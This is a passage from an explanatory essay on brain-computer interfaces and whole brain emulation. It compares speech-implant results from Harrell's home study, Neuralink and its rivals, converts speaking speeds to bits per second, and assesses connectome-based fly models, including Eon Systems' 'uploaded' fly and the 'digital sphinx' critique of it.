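The first term measures how well the sentence fits the brain signals, the second measures how likely people are to say it, and λ sets the weight of the second. If the network can't tell whether a word began with b or p, the second term will favour "pear" over "bear" after "I ate a". *A Lost Voice Regained* describes an earlier version of the system, which listed the 100 most likely sentences and used a large language model to help rank them. A speech synthesiser can then read the top-ranked sentence aloud in a copy of the voice Harrell had before his illness.

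The language model removes many mistakes, but those that remain can be hard to spot because they are in good English, with no misspelt words to alert the reader. For example, Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct".

Harrell controls a cursor in much the same way. He imagines moving his right hand, and a second decoder converts the brain activity into a speed and direction on the screen, while a third detects clicks. All three decoders use the same electrodes. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he says that to work independently he needed a mouse as well as speech.

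### Why writing into the brain is harder

Researchers can read speech from the brain without knowing what each neuron does, because the decoder learns from examples. If an electrode misses its target, the decoder can use whatever signals the electrode picks up instead. To write information in, though, a device has to produce a pattern of activity that the brain will treat as meaningful. Current from an electrode spreads to many neurons around the tip, including fibres passing through, and makes neurons that would normally fire at different times fire together.

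Training a stimulator is also slower than training a decoder. A person can attempt hundreds of known sentences in a few hours, and each gives the decoder a correct answer to learn from. Someone testing a stimulator has to try a pattern, ask what the person noticed, and try again. A stimulation mistake can, at worst, set off a seizure, which is far more serious than the wrong word a decoder might put on a screen.

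Devices that write into the brain or its nerves work best where the layout is known. A cochlear implant stimulates a nerve whose fibres are arranged by pitch, and the visual cortex contains a rough map of what the eyes see. Nobody has a comparable map for an argument or a memory. Neuralink's trials reflect the greater difficulty of writing into the brain than reading from it. A 2026 version of its *Clinical Trials* page listed active trials for controlling devices and decoding speech, but the trial of its implant for restoring sight was still upcoming, and the milestone reported for that implant was its use in a blind cat.

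The modified-brain view depends on this harder half of the problem, since an implant that only reads can't improve its user's thinking.

### Nearly two years at home

Before Card's study, BCIs that decode speech this well had mostly worked in sessions run by researchers. Harrell used his at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, with his carers connecting it each morning in about 20 minutes. Once they were allowed to connect it without the research team, he used it on 364 of 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours a day, and he kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, up from 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse.

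Harrell passed 99 per cent accuracy when he copied sentences from a screen and tried to say them aloud, at about 31 words a minute. He later found it less tiring to mouth the words silently. This raised his speed to about 50 words a minute in the tests, but his accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent. Press summaries tend to combine the speed he reached by mouthing silently with the accuracy he reached when trying to speak aloud.

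Everyday conversation was harder still. He judged 53.3 per cent of his sentences exactly right, corrected another 12.9 per cent, and rated 26.1 per cent mostly correct. The rest, about one in thirteen, were wrong. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, which allows a rough estimate of the errors per word. If each word has an independent chance e of being wrong, a whole sentence is right with probability

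(1 − e)^10.7 = 0.533

so e is about 5.7 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in the worst sentences. He was a strict judge, though, and counted "cats" for "cat" as a mistake, and for most of the study he was using an older decoder than the one that later set the record of 99.2 per cent.

The study had one participant, and Card and colleagues don't know how well the system would work for others. The system also ran on four computers on a cart that could not leave the house. Still, the study is by far the best evidence that a speech implant can be useful in someone's life, and most later claims still have no comparable evidence.

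### Neuralink and its rivals

On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced early results from VOICE, its speech trial. One participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, using a 125,000-word vocabulary, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the company had published no paper and had not disclosed what kind of test it used. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, adds that 75 words a minute might be the top speed or the average, and that the participant might have been copying set sentences.

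The table compares the result with earlier ones, each from a single participant. The speed and error rate for Stanford's 2023 study come from its abstract, which Stanford Health Care reproduces. For the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the speed comes from 江流川 and the error rate from Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* (2024).

| Trial | Words a minute | Words wrong | Conditions |
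|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | Research sessions |
| UCSF, 2023 | 78 | About 25% | Research sessions, smaller vocabulary |
| Harrell, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% | Copying sentences |
| Harrell, 2026 | 50 | 3.5% | Copying sentences silently |
| Harrell, 2026 | 56 | Probably 6% or more | Everyday use over 19 months |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | First week, test not disclosed |

Neuralink was therefore the first to combine that speed with so few errors, though it was not the fastest. It also reached this level quickly, whereas *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports that Harrell's system still got 9.8 per cent of words wrong on its second day and needed more training to reach 2.5 per cent. Neuralink's result is better than anything in the table if its participant was speaking freely. If the participant was copying, the fairer comparison is with Harrell's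 3.5 per cent, and Neuralink's system was faster but less accurate.

Neuralink plans to recruit about six people for VOICE, a safety study. It will mainly measure harm from the device or the surgery during the first 12 months, with speech as a secondary outcome. The trial's registration, summarised in FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*, gives October 2028 as the completion date.

Paradromics, an American company, is probably the closest commercial rival in speech. Its first long-term participant, a woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease, received the implant in June 2026. Paradromics (2026) announced that by September she was choosing her own words and had talked to her grandchildren by phone. The company quoted two sentences decoded without a mistake, but it gave no speed or error rate, and two selected examples are weak evidence of overall performance. The device sits entirely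 under the skin and sends its data wirelessly, while Harrell's wires pass through his scalp.

Electrodes on the surface of the brain record less detail than electrodes inside it, but they can also be useful. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* describes a person with ALS who had surface electrodes. The system recognised six spoken commands with a median accuracy of about 91 per cent and needed no retraining for three months. A person can use six commands to run a television or call a carer, but not to hold a conversation.

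In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink begin LINK, which the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study whose results a regulator can use to decide whether to allow a device on the market. More than 30 people had received Neuralink's implant by then. Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the announcement did not give the number of participants or the length of the trial, but said that people with ALS may be eligible. The implant remains experimental, and good results would not guarantee approval.

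### How much information gets through

Converting words per minute into bits per second makes it easier to compare speech with other activities. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Words that a listener could have guessed carry few bits, so the result depends on how many bits per word one assumes.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, considered a typist who produces 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, that is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so a word carries about five, and

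bits per second = words per minute × 5 / 60

At 5 bits per word, Neuralink's 75 words a minute come to 6.25 bits a second before allowing for errors. Correcting the text would mean identifying the wrong words, which takes about 0.3 bits per word at this error rate, and supplying the right ones, which takes about 0.3 more. Subtracting both leaves 4.4 bits per word, or 5.5 bits a second. The table ignores errors and assumes a typical silent reading speed of 240 words a minute.

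| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Harrell's head-operated mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Harrell's implant at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's speech trial | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |

Other assumptions give much larger numbers. Paradromics puts transcribed speech at about 40 bits a second, which is 15 bits per word at 160 words a minute. Neuralink's result would then be about 19 bits a second. Whatever the number of bits per word, the Neuralink participant communicated a little under half as fast as a healthy person talking.

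### Whether the link or the brain is slower

Elon Musk has long complained that speech and typing are too slow to convey everything in a person's head. Zheng and Meister's work suggests that a faster link might not help much. They surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people do nearly all of these at roughly 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second. The rate counts only differences that affect the outcome. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this includes which key a typist presses but not how hard. Markus Meister described the rate to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

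On this estimate, the link is still the bottleneck for someone like Harrell, who gets fewer than five bits a second through his implant, and doubling its speed would help him considerably. A healthy person who talks or types quickly is already at about the limit, so even a perfect implant would add little. Nuwer, reviewing Zheng and Meister's paper, concluded that Musk would probably be disappointed by his direct link if he built it (reposted in Bownds, 2025).

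Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told the *New York Times* that including them would make the rate vastly higher, though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024). His objection matters more for implants that control artificial legs, which have to make thousands of small adjustments that nobody thinks about, than for implants used to tell an AI what to do.

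The survey's results on perception and memory show that people can be slow at these tasks even when answering takes hardly any movement. This is evidence against another possible objection, that hands and mouths set the limit and that researchers have never been able to measure a mind without them. But some thoughts are very hard to put into words. An architect might need several minutes to describe a staircase they are picturing, and an implant that could send the picture directly would save most of that time.

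How much it saved would depend on how complete the picture was. If the architect can't say how many steps the staircase has, she may not have decided, and no link can transmit a decision she hasn't made. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* similarly argues that recording from more neurons may not help a person form the next intention any sooner. Shulman's argument about keeping pace with AI was much the same, and neither argument depends on the limit being exactly 10 bits a second.

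### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

Implant users have come closest to healthy people's performance in moving a cursor. Researchers measure this with a grid on which one square lights up at a time and the user has to select it. With N squares, the usual formula is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (right selections − wrong selections) / seconds

On a grid of 196 squares, each correct selection is worth 7.6 bits. Harrell averaged 2.9 bits a second, or one correct selection about every 2.6 seconds. Other users have probably done better. Paradromics says its benchmark results of 100 and 200 bits a second are 10 to 20 times higher than those in BrainGate's or Neuralink's trials, which would put the best results in those trials at about 10 bits a second.

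Ten bits a second would be a remarkable recovery for a paralysed person, but healthy people can do better. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives the company's best internal score as 17.1 bits a second, presumably by someone with a working hand and an ordinary mouse. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, played its version of the grid game every day, so a fair comparison would be with healthy people who had practised as much. The gap is wider in typing. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, a third of a fast typist's speed.

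The choice of grid also matters. Card and colleagues had Harrell repeat the task with an eye tracker, a camera under the screen that needs no surgery. The implant was faster on small squares, at 2.9 bits a second against 0.8, but the eye tracker was faster on larger ones, at 2.6 against 1.7. People who can move their eyes and enlarge the buttons can therefore get some of the implant's benefits from an eye tracker.

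None of these trials has measured whether an implant improves memory or reasoning, and faster cursor control would not make anyone cleverer. Paradromics's benchmark of 200 bits a second is five times its own figure for speech, but the company set it before its clinical trial began, and it measures how much the hardware can carry rather than how much a person can express with it. Neuralink hopes to put its implant in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025). Until somebody does that, the modified-brain view has no direct evidence that implants can take people beyond normal ability.

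### What can go wrong

Implanting electrodes in the brain can cause bleeding, infection or a stroke. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* said in January 2026 that Neuralink had reported no serious adverse events among its first 21 participants. That is encouraging, but 21 people are too few to show that the operation is safe. Even if it seriously harmed 13 per cent of patients, a group that size would have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no serious harm. To rule out a risk of one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence, surgeons would need about 3,000 consecutive patients without serious harm.

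A trial large enough to get a brain implant approved for ALS may be much too small to justify selling it to everyone. A person who cannot speak may reasonably accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of harm, but a healthy office worker who can already type would be foolish to accept it.

Electrodes can also stop working. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes still worked, and 39 per cent of the second recipient's. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, so Arbaugh had about 100 to 150 left. Harrell started with only 256, but more than 90 per cent of them, or at least 230, were still picking up spikes after 19 months. Neuralink's engineers recovered good cursor control with Arbaugh's remaining electrodes, and later recipients may have lost fewer.

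The effect of losing electrodes is hard to judge. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* describes two BrainGate participants who typed by attempting finger movements. One had 384 electrodes and reached 110 characters a minute, while the other had 128 and reached 47. Having fewer electrodes may explain the slower speed, but the slower typist also had ALS, and two people are too few to separate the causes.

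Synchron, another American company, avoids open brain surgery by threading its electrodes through a blood vessel. Blackwell (2026), in *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them*, reports no safety events in six patients over twelve months, though that is a very small sample. The device is slower than implants that require open surgery, because electrodes inside a blood vessel can't get as close to individual neurons. Paradromics, a competitor, claims that its own benchmark is 100 to 200 times faster than Synchron's reported performance, which would put Synchron at one or two bits a second.

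A decoder that runs all day, as Harrell's does, creates a privacy problem. He can switch on a privacy mode that stops the researchers from keeping the data, and the system currently produces words only when he tries to speak. But Paradromics has also found distinct patterns for imagined speech, which people use to rehearse remarks before deciding whether to make them. A decoder for imagined speech would help people who are too tired or too paralysed to attempt to speak, but it would need a very reliable way to distinguish remarks the user wants to make from those she has decided to keep to herself.

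People who rely on an implant also rely on whoever maintains it. The software in Harrell's system adjusts itself continuously as the signals from his brain drift. If support ended, he could go back to about six words a minute and might be unable to do his job. Tesla North describes a medical student who uses his Neuralink for up to 17 hours a day. Some participants in earlier trials lost their implants when the money ran out. Changing supplier would require another operation.

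### Reading the brain from outside

Devices that need no surgery would avoid most of these dangers and could reach far more people. Several companies hope to build them but have shown much less than the implant makers.

Bridge Neurotech, founded in 2026, wants to read brain activity through the skull with ultrasound and use AI to decode it. Its founder, Will Biederman, designed the chip in Neuralink's first implants and later led work on a miniature ultrasound device for imaging the human brain. In October the company had $13.5 million and was recruiting healthy adults for its first human study, in which they would do simple tasks while the device measured their brain activity. It was also recruiting people who have had part of the skull replaced with certain plastic implants, which should block less ultrasound than bone. Merge Labs is also working on an ultrasound interface. Sam Altman backs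 the company, and its name recalls his argument for merging with AI. Constantin mentions no results from either company's device.

Ultrasound is poorly suited to decoding speech because it detects changes in blood flow, which follow the activity of neurons by a second or more and last for several seconds. At 75 words a minute, a new word begins every 0.8 seconds, so the signals from neighbouring words would overlap. Ultrasound may suit slower tasks, such as detecting which of a few activities someone is doing or whether they are paying attention.

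Conduit, a start-up, instead collects huge amounts of brain data from outside the head to train a model that turns thoughts into text. Naomi Bashkansky, who left OpenAI to join Conduit, sets out the plan in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026). She imagines putting on a headband in 2027 and having an AI agent act on her thoughts as she looks at a graph, without her typing or even forming the words. She expects the device to send mental images directly by 2030 and to write information back into the brain by 2035. These are an employee's forecasts, which she calls optimistic but highly plausible.

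Conduit's model represents meanings as lists of numbers, and her evidence is that the similarity between its predictions and what people wrote rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours of data. Each tenfold increase in data therefore adds the same amount of similarity. If going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 raised the similarity by 0.1, the next 0.1 would take another 90,000 hours. She does not give the similarity itself or say how often the text is right, and she is deliberately vague about the hardware.

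Bashkansky argues that imperfect decoding can still be useful, just as a map helps a phone estimate its location from a poor GPS signal. That is reasonable, and Harrell's language model does something similar. But a model given the contents of someone's screen can often predict her next request without any brain data. For example, someone looking at an unlabeled graph probably wants labels. To show that the headband contributes something, Conduit would have to run the same model on the same screens with another person's brain signals swapped in, and publish how much worse the predictions became.

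## Laboratory attempts to copy a brain into a computer

Brain implants can work with a few hundred electrodes because a decoder needs only a sample of the brain's activity. Whole brain emulation, the other route in the modified-brain view, needs nearly all of the brain's neurons and the connections between them. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons, but researchers have made a good deal of progress on parts of the problem.

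*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a plan that later work has largely followed. Technicians would scan a brain, software would turn the scan into a model, and a computer would run the model. The builders would need a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but they would not need to understand how a brain produces thought. Similarly, a programmer can make an old video game run on a new computer by reproducing what the old chip did with each instruction, without knowing the rules of the game.

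Emulation is possible only if the brain has a level below which the details don't matter, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A computer has such a level, since a programmer can ignore the movements of single electrons, but a turbulent fluid does not, because small eddies can change large ones. At the workshop that led to their roadmap, most participants guessed that the right level for a brain lies between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them.

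The roadmap also ranks achievements from lowest to highest. The lowest are a complete scan, a list of parts, and a database that combines them. The next is a model that produces basic brain activity, such as the patterns of sleep or waking. This is followed by a model with all the behaviour and learning typical of a species, and then one that resembles a particular individual's brain more closely than it resembles any other. Sandberg and Bostrom put consciousness and personal identity at the top and left both aside.

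A later edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum criteria for separating emulations from simulations, which only have to match a brain's outputs. An emulation must include nearly all the neurons, use an accurate map of their synapses, distinguish cell types, represent each neuron at least as a single point that can fire, and run on the timescale of individual spikes. The criteria don't include learning, so a model could meet them even if its synapses never changed. A model that meets them is only a candidate, and researchers still have to test how faithful it is.

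### Mapping the wiring

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and an ordinary light microscope blurs together objects much less than 250 nanometres apart. Technicians therefore use electron microscopes, which resolve far finer detail. They preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice. At 30 nanometres a slice, one millimetre of tissue makes about 33,000 slices. Software then lines up the pictures and traces each neuron from one slice to the next.

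A single tracing mistake can join two neurons and create thousands of false connections, so people have to check the work. In an early trial on a fly's brain, people spent an average of 11.2 hours tracing each neuron. At that rate, one person would have needed about 780 working years to trace the whole brain. FlyWire, an international project, used AI for most of the tracing and finished a map of 139,255 neurons after about 33 person-years of checking.

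Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of the image. Researchers fill preserved tissue with a gel, loosen the tissue's structure and add water, which makes the gel swell and stretch the tissue with it. If the tissue expands to 16 times its original length in every direction, a light microscope with a resolution of 300 nanometres can separate points that were originally about 19 nanometres apart. Researchers can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. One version gives neurons different combinations of 18 proteins so that software can tell which fragments belong to the same neuron. This allows 262,143 combinations, far fewer than the 70 million neurons in a mouse, but the labels are mainly needed to distinguish a neuron from its neighbours.

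Both methods destroy the brain. The chemicals that preserve it stop all cell activity, and the tissue is then either sliced or held in a swollen gel. This matters to researchers as well as to anyone hoping to be copied, because scientists who notice a gap in their data after the scan can't run another test on the animal.

A finished wiring map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not which receptors the synapses have, and these determine what a signal does. Glutamate, for example, excites most of the neurons it reaches in a human brain but often inhibits them in a fly's. Maps made with electron microscopes also leave out neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can travel beyond a synapse and act for seconds to hours. The worm has more than 300 of them. When researchers switched on worm neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, the signals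 often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring, because some bypassed the synapses (Zanichelli and colleagues).

Microscope images also do not show the rules by which synapses change during learning. A synapse's size is a clue to its present strength, but not to how much it will strengthen with use or what would weaken it. Two synapses that look identical might change in opposite ways after the same experience.

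### Learning how neurons behave and change

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording the brain while it is alive. The main method for watching many neurons at once is calcium imaging, which uses an engineered protein that glows when a neuron fires and calcium enters the cell. Young zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can follow about 80 per cent of the neurons in their brains, but usually at only about one picture a second. Some of these neurons fire in bursts of 40 or 50 spikes a second, which appear as a single glow in one picture. Newer proteins respond to voltage and can show individual spikes, though in fewer neurons and for shorter periods. No method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

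Copying a brain requires intervening in its activity as well as recording it. If neurons A and B always fire together just before neuron C, a recording can't show which of them drives C. A scientist can find out by silencing A and seeing whether C still fires. Optogenetics makes this possible by giving chosen neurons a protein that lets light switch them on or off. Without such experiments, modellers can often find several quite different settings for a model that reproduce the same recordings, and at most one of them matches how the brain works.

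Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that models are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. A single graphics chip can run a model the size of an insect's nervous system, but researchers rarely have a recording and a wiring map from the same animal. The imbalance gets worse in larger brains. A dead brain can be preserved for as long as it takes to scan its wiring, but activity has to be recorded in living tissue, which scatters light. In a mouse, individual cells can be imaged clearly only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres.

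Learning is especially hard to measure because it takes place over days or years, so many models freeze the strengths of the synapses. Such a model can use the knowledge in its wiring and hold information briefly through continuing activity, but it can't store a new memory. A real fly gradually stops responding to a harmless touch, and a male courts less for a while after females reject him. A frozen model would react to the hundredth touch much as it did to the first. It also couldn't correct its builders' mistakes through practice. A person with new glasses soon adjusts her reach, but a frozen copy with slightly wrong signals from its eyes would keep missing when it reached for a cup.

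### From the worm to the human brain

Even a good brain model does little without surroundings to sense and a body to move. When an animal turns its head, its view changes, and its brain responds to the new view. Researchers therefore connect brain models to simulated bodies in virtual surroundings, so that each movement affects what the model senses next. The table shows roughly what was available to them in 2025.

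| | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, several animals | About half |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Much of the brain, but rarely as single cells |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | About 1 million |
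| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Hundreds |

Biologists published a wiring map of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They combined data from several worms. Later maps showed that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so the original map may not match any individual worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a detailed simulated body that can crawl, but its neurons sent signals to the muscles and received none from the senses.

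BAAIWorm, a worm simulation that appeared in 2024, links brain, body and environment in a closed loop, so the model's movements change what it senses. It has 136 model neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and a soft body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a chemical as a real worm does. Its synaptic strengths were chosen to reproduce recorded activity, since nobody had measured them all. It lacks more than half of the worm's neurons, and no worm model includes neuropeptides.

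Another approach is to train a neural network to predict a worm's brain activity from earlier activity, without using the brain's wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained such networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 14 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Because even a worm requires so much data, prediction alone looks like a poor way to copy a person.

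The fly has a much larger brain and a better map. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire's map into a working model of about 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same rule:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage (−52 millivolts), T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons. Whenever a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between the two and falls by the same amount for each inhibitory one. It then decays toward zero over several milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, a resting neuron will fire if a little over 160 excitatory synapses act on it at the same moment.

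The model's reported accuracy of 91 per cent is the share of its 164 predictions about feeding and grooming that agreed with experiments on real flies. It does not measure how closely the model resembles a whole fly. A typical prediction was whether switching on one type of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues tested 106 types of neuron this way.

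| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted none | 4 types | 91 types |

The model correctly predicted 101 of the 106, or 95 per cent. But most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, so always guessing "no extension" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 per cent. It is more telling that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do cause extension. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this screen was 84 per cent.

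That is still impressive for a model with a single adjustable number, the strength of one synapse. Shiu and colleagues set that number so that sugar would strongly activate a particular motor neuron in the proboscis. Many of the feeding predictions concern the same motor neuron, so the grooming predictions are a more independent test. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and experiments confirmed this. The wiring also matters. With the real connections, sugar activated the motor neuron in every run, but when they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, it did so in only 1 of 100 versions.

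The model's failures follow from what it leaves out. A type of neuron called Phantom inhibits other neurons but makes flies extend the proboscis, probably by silencing a second inhibitory neuron that prevents the movement. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also misjudges a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides that the model omits. The model does not reach the roadmap's third rung, which requires the activity of a sleeping or waking brain, because its neurons are silent at rest.

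Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before the scan, they recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same region for nearly 20 hours. This is the best match of structure and activity in any mammal, but it covers only about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain. By January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of the long output fibres. Images of the whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about half an exabyte, or 500 million gigabytes.

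Models of mouse and rat brains have been built without most of the real wiring. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of a young rat's cortex in detail and connected them largely according to which fibres passed close to one another. Another group trained a neural network on recordings from mice watching films. The network can predict how visual neurons will respond to films outside its training data, but it was not designed to reproduce the connections of a real cortex. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 study, calls large language models brain simulators, and this network is a simulation in the same sense.

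Computers can already run as many simplified neurons as a human brain contains. The Digital Twin Brain has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and runs on about 14,000 graphics chips. One second of its activity takes one to two minutes to compute. Its builders used brain scans of living people to estimate how densely each small block of tissue connects to the others, then filled in the individual connections statistically. Across the cortex, its activity had a correlation of 0.75 with a person's scans, which average over huge numbers of neurons. The model can't contain anyone's memories, because no one has measured the synapses that would hold them, and it adds very little to knowledge of how to copy a person.

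### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, walking on and starting to eat. The video spread widely on social media, and the company soon published a technical explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), in which it claimed much less than it had in the announcement.

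Eon had combined models that other researchers had already published. The brain model came from Philip Shiu, who had become Eon's head of engineering. He also owns shares in the company, as disclosed in the 2025 report on brain emulation, which he co-wrote. A second model supplied the visual system. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real one.

The parts exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, software activates the taste neurons in the brain model and calculates how the rest of the brain responds. It then reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. A fly has more than a thousand of these. In Eon's version, two types control steering, another sets the walking speed and another starts grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies,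 then work out how to move the legs.

Eon compared this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the fly's path, but it means the most lifelike part of the video, the leg movements, came from the controllers and not the copied wiring.

The company acknowledged other limits. Its engineers had chosen by hand how strongly each brain signal should affect the body. The visual system was "somewhat 'decorative'", because its activity hardly changed what the fly did. Looming shadows activated the escape neurons in the brain model, but the engineers had not yet connected these neurons to an escape movement in the body. The fly could not learn, and it had no hunger or hormones to vary its responses over time. Eon warned that its results did not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover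 all of a fly's behaviour.

About two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington replied with a deliberately absurd model. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected a worm's brain to a fly's body. They sent signals from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train a separate neural network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The result, which they called a digital sphinx, walked very much like a fly.

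Worms have no legs, so their wiring cannot encode how to walk on six. All the learning took place in the network between the worm's brain and the fly's body. The worm's neurons gave that network a rich enough mixture of signals, and random connections would probably have worked as well. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body the way Eon did.

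The comparison is not exact. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, while Eon describes connections set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's description is right, the brain model determined some of the fly's behavior, such as when it stopped to groom, without being trained to do so. But Shiu and colleagues had already tested those circuits in 2024, with better controls and without a body. The video usefully demonstrated how to connect the parts, but it added hardly any new evidence that the brain was a faithful copy. Shiu largely accepted this, telling The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly was not "a full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

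A similar thing happened on a larger scale in September, after the release of a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that the map contained more than 166,000 neurons and that programmers had already connected it to *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly in the title seemed to slice blocks in time to music, but its maker had trained it heavily on one song. It made little use of what it saw and could not play other songs.

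### What would be better evidence

Lifelike movement is weak evidence because a body and a well-trained controller can produce it with almost any brain attached. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that a simple control would be to replace the real wiring with random connections and see whether the fly does the same things. Everything else, including the amount of training, should stay the same. If the scrambled fly walks, turns and feeds just as well, those abilities provide no evidence about the map. Shiu and colleagues ran much the same control on their brain model when they shuffled its connections.

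Researchers could also test the model with interventions that nobody used to build it. They might silence one type of neuron in the model and in a hundred real flies, then compare how the behaviour of each changes. A model may match normal behaviour perfectly and still fail this test if its parts don't do the same jobs as the fly's.

Neither test shows that the model copies one particular animal, which is what a person hoping to survive as an emulation would care about. Researchers could test this in flies too, because even genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right, that last for days. Suppose scientists recorded the habits of 20 flies, scanned their brains and built a model of each, and someone who had not seen the recordings tried to match every model to its fly. Guessing would produce one correct match on average. Eight correct matches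 would be strong evidence that the scans had captured something individual. If the matching failed, the researchers could add more detail, such as receptor types, and try again, which would help to show how much detail an emulation needs.

Researchers recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and they are now mapping the same fish's wiring. They will then be able to test whether knowing a brain's connections helps a model predict its activity, particularly in situations left out when fitting the model.

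### Dangers on the way to a full copy

A distorted copy could be hard to recognise. The fly model got feeding broadly right but missed the effect of Phantom, so a model can pass many tests of a behaviour without reproducing all of its causes. A copied person might do her old job well but have lost part of her conscience, as Bostrom feared, and her colleagues might not notice until she was under unusual pressure. The best protection would be to test how the copy responds to interventions as well as how it converses, but few people would volunteer to have their own brains disrupted for the comparison.

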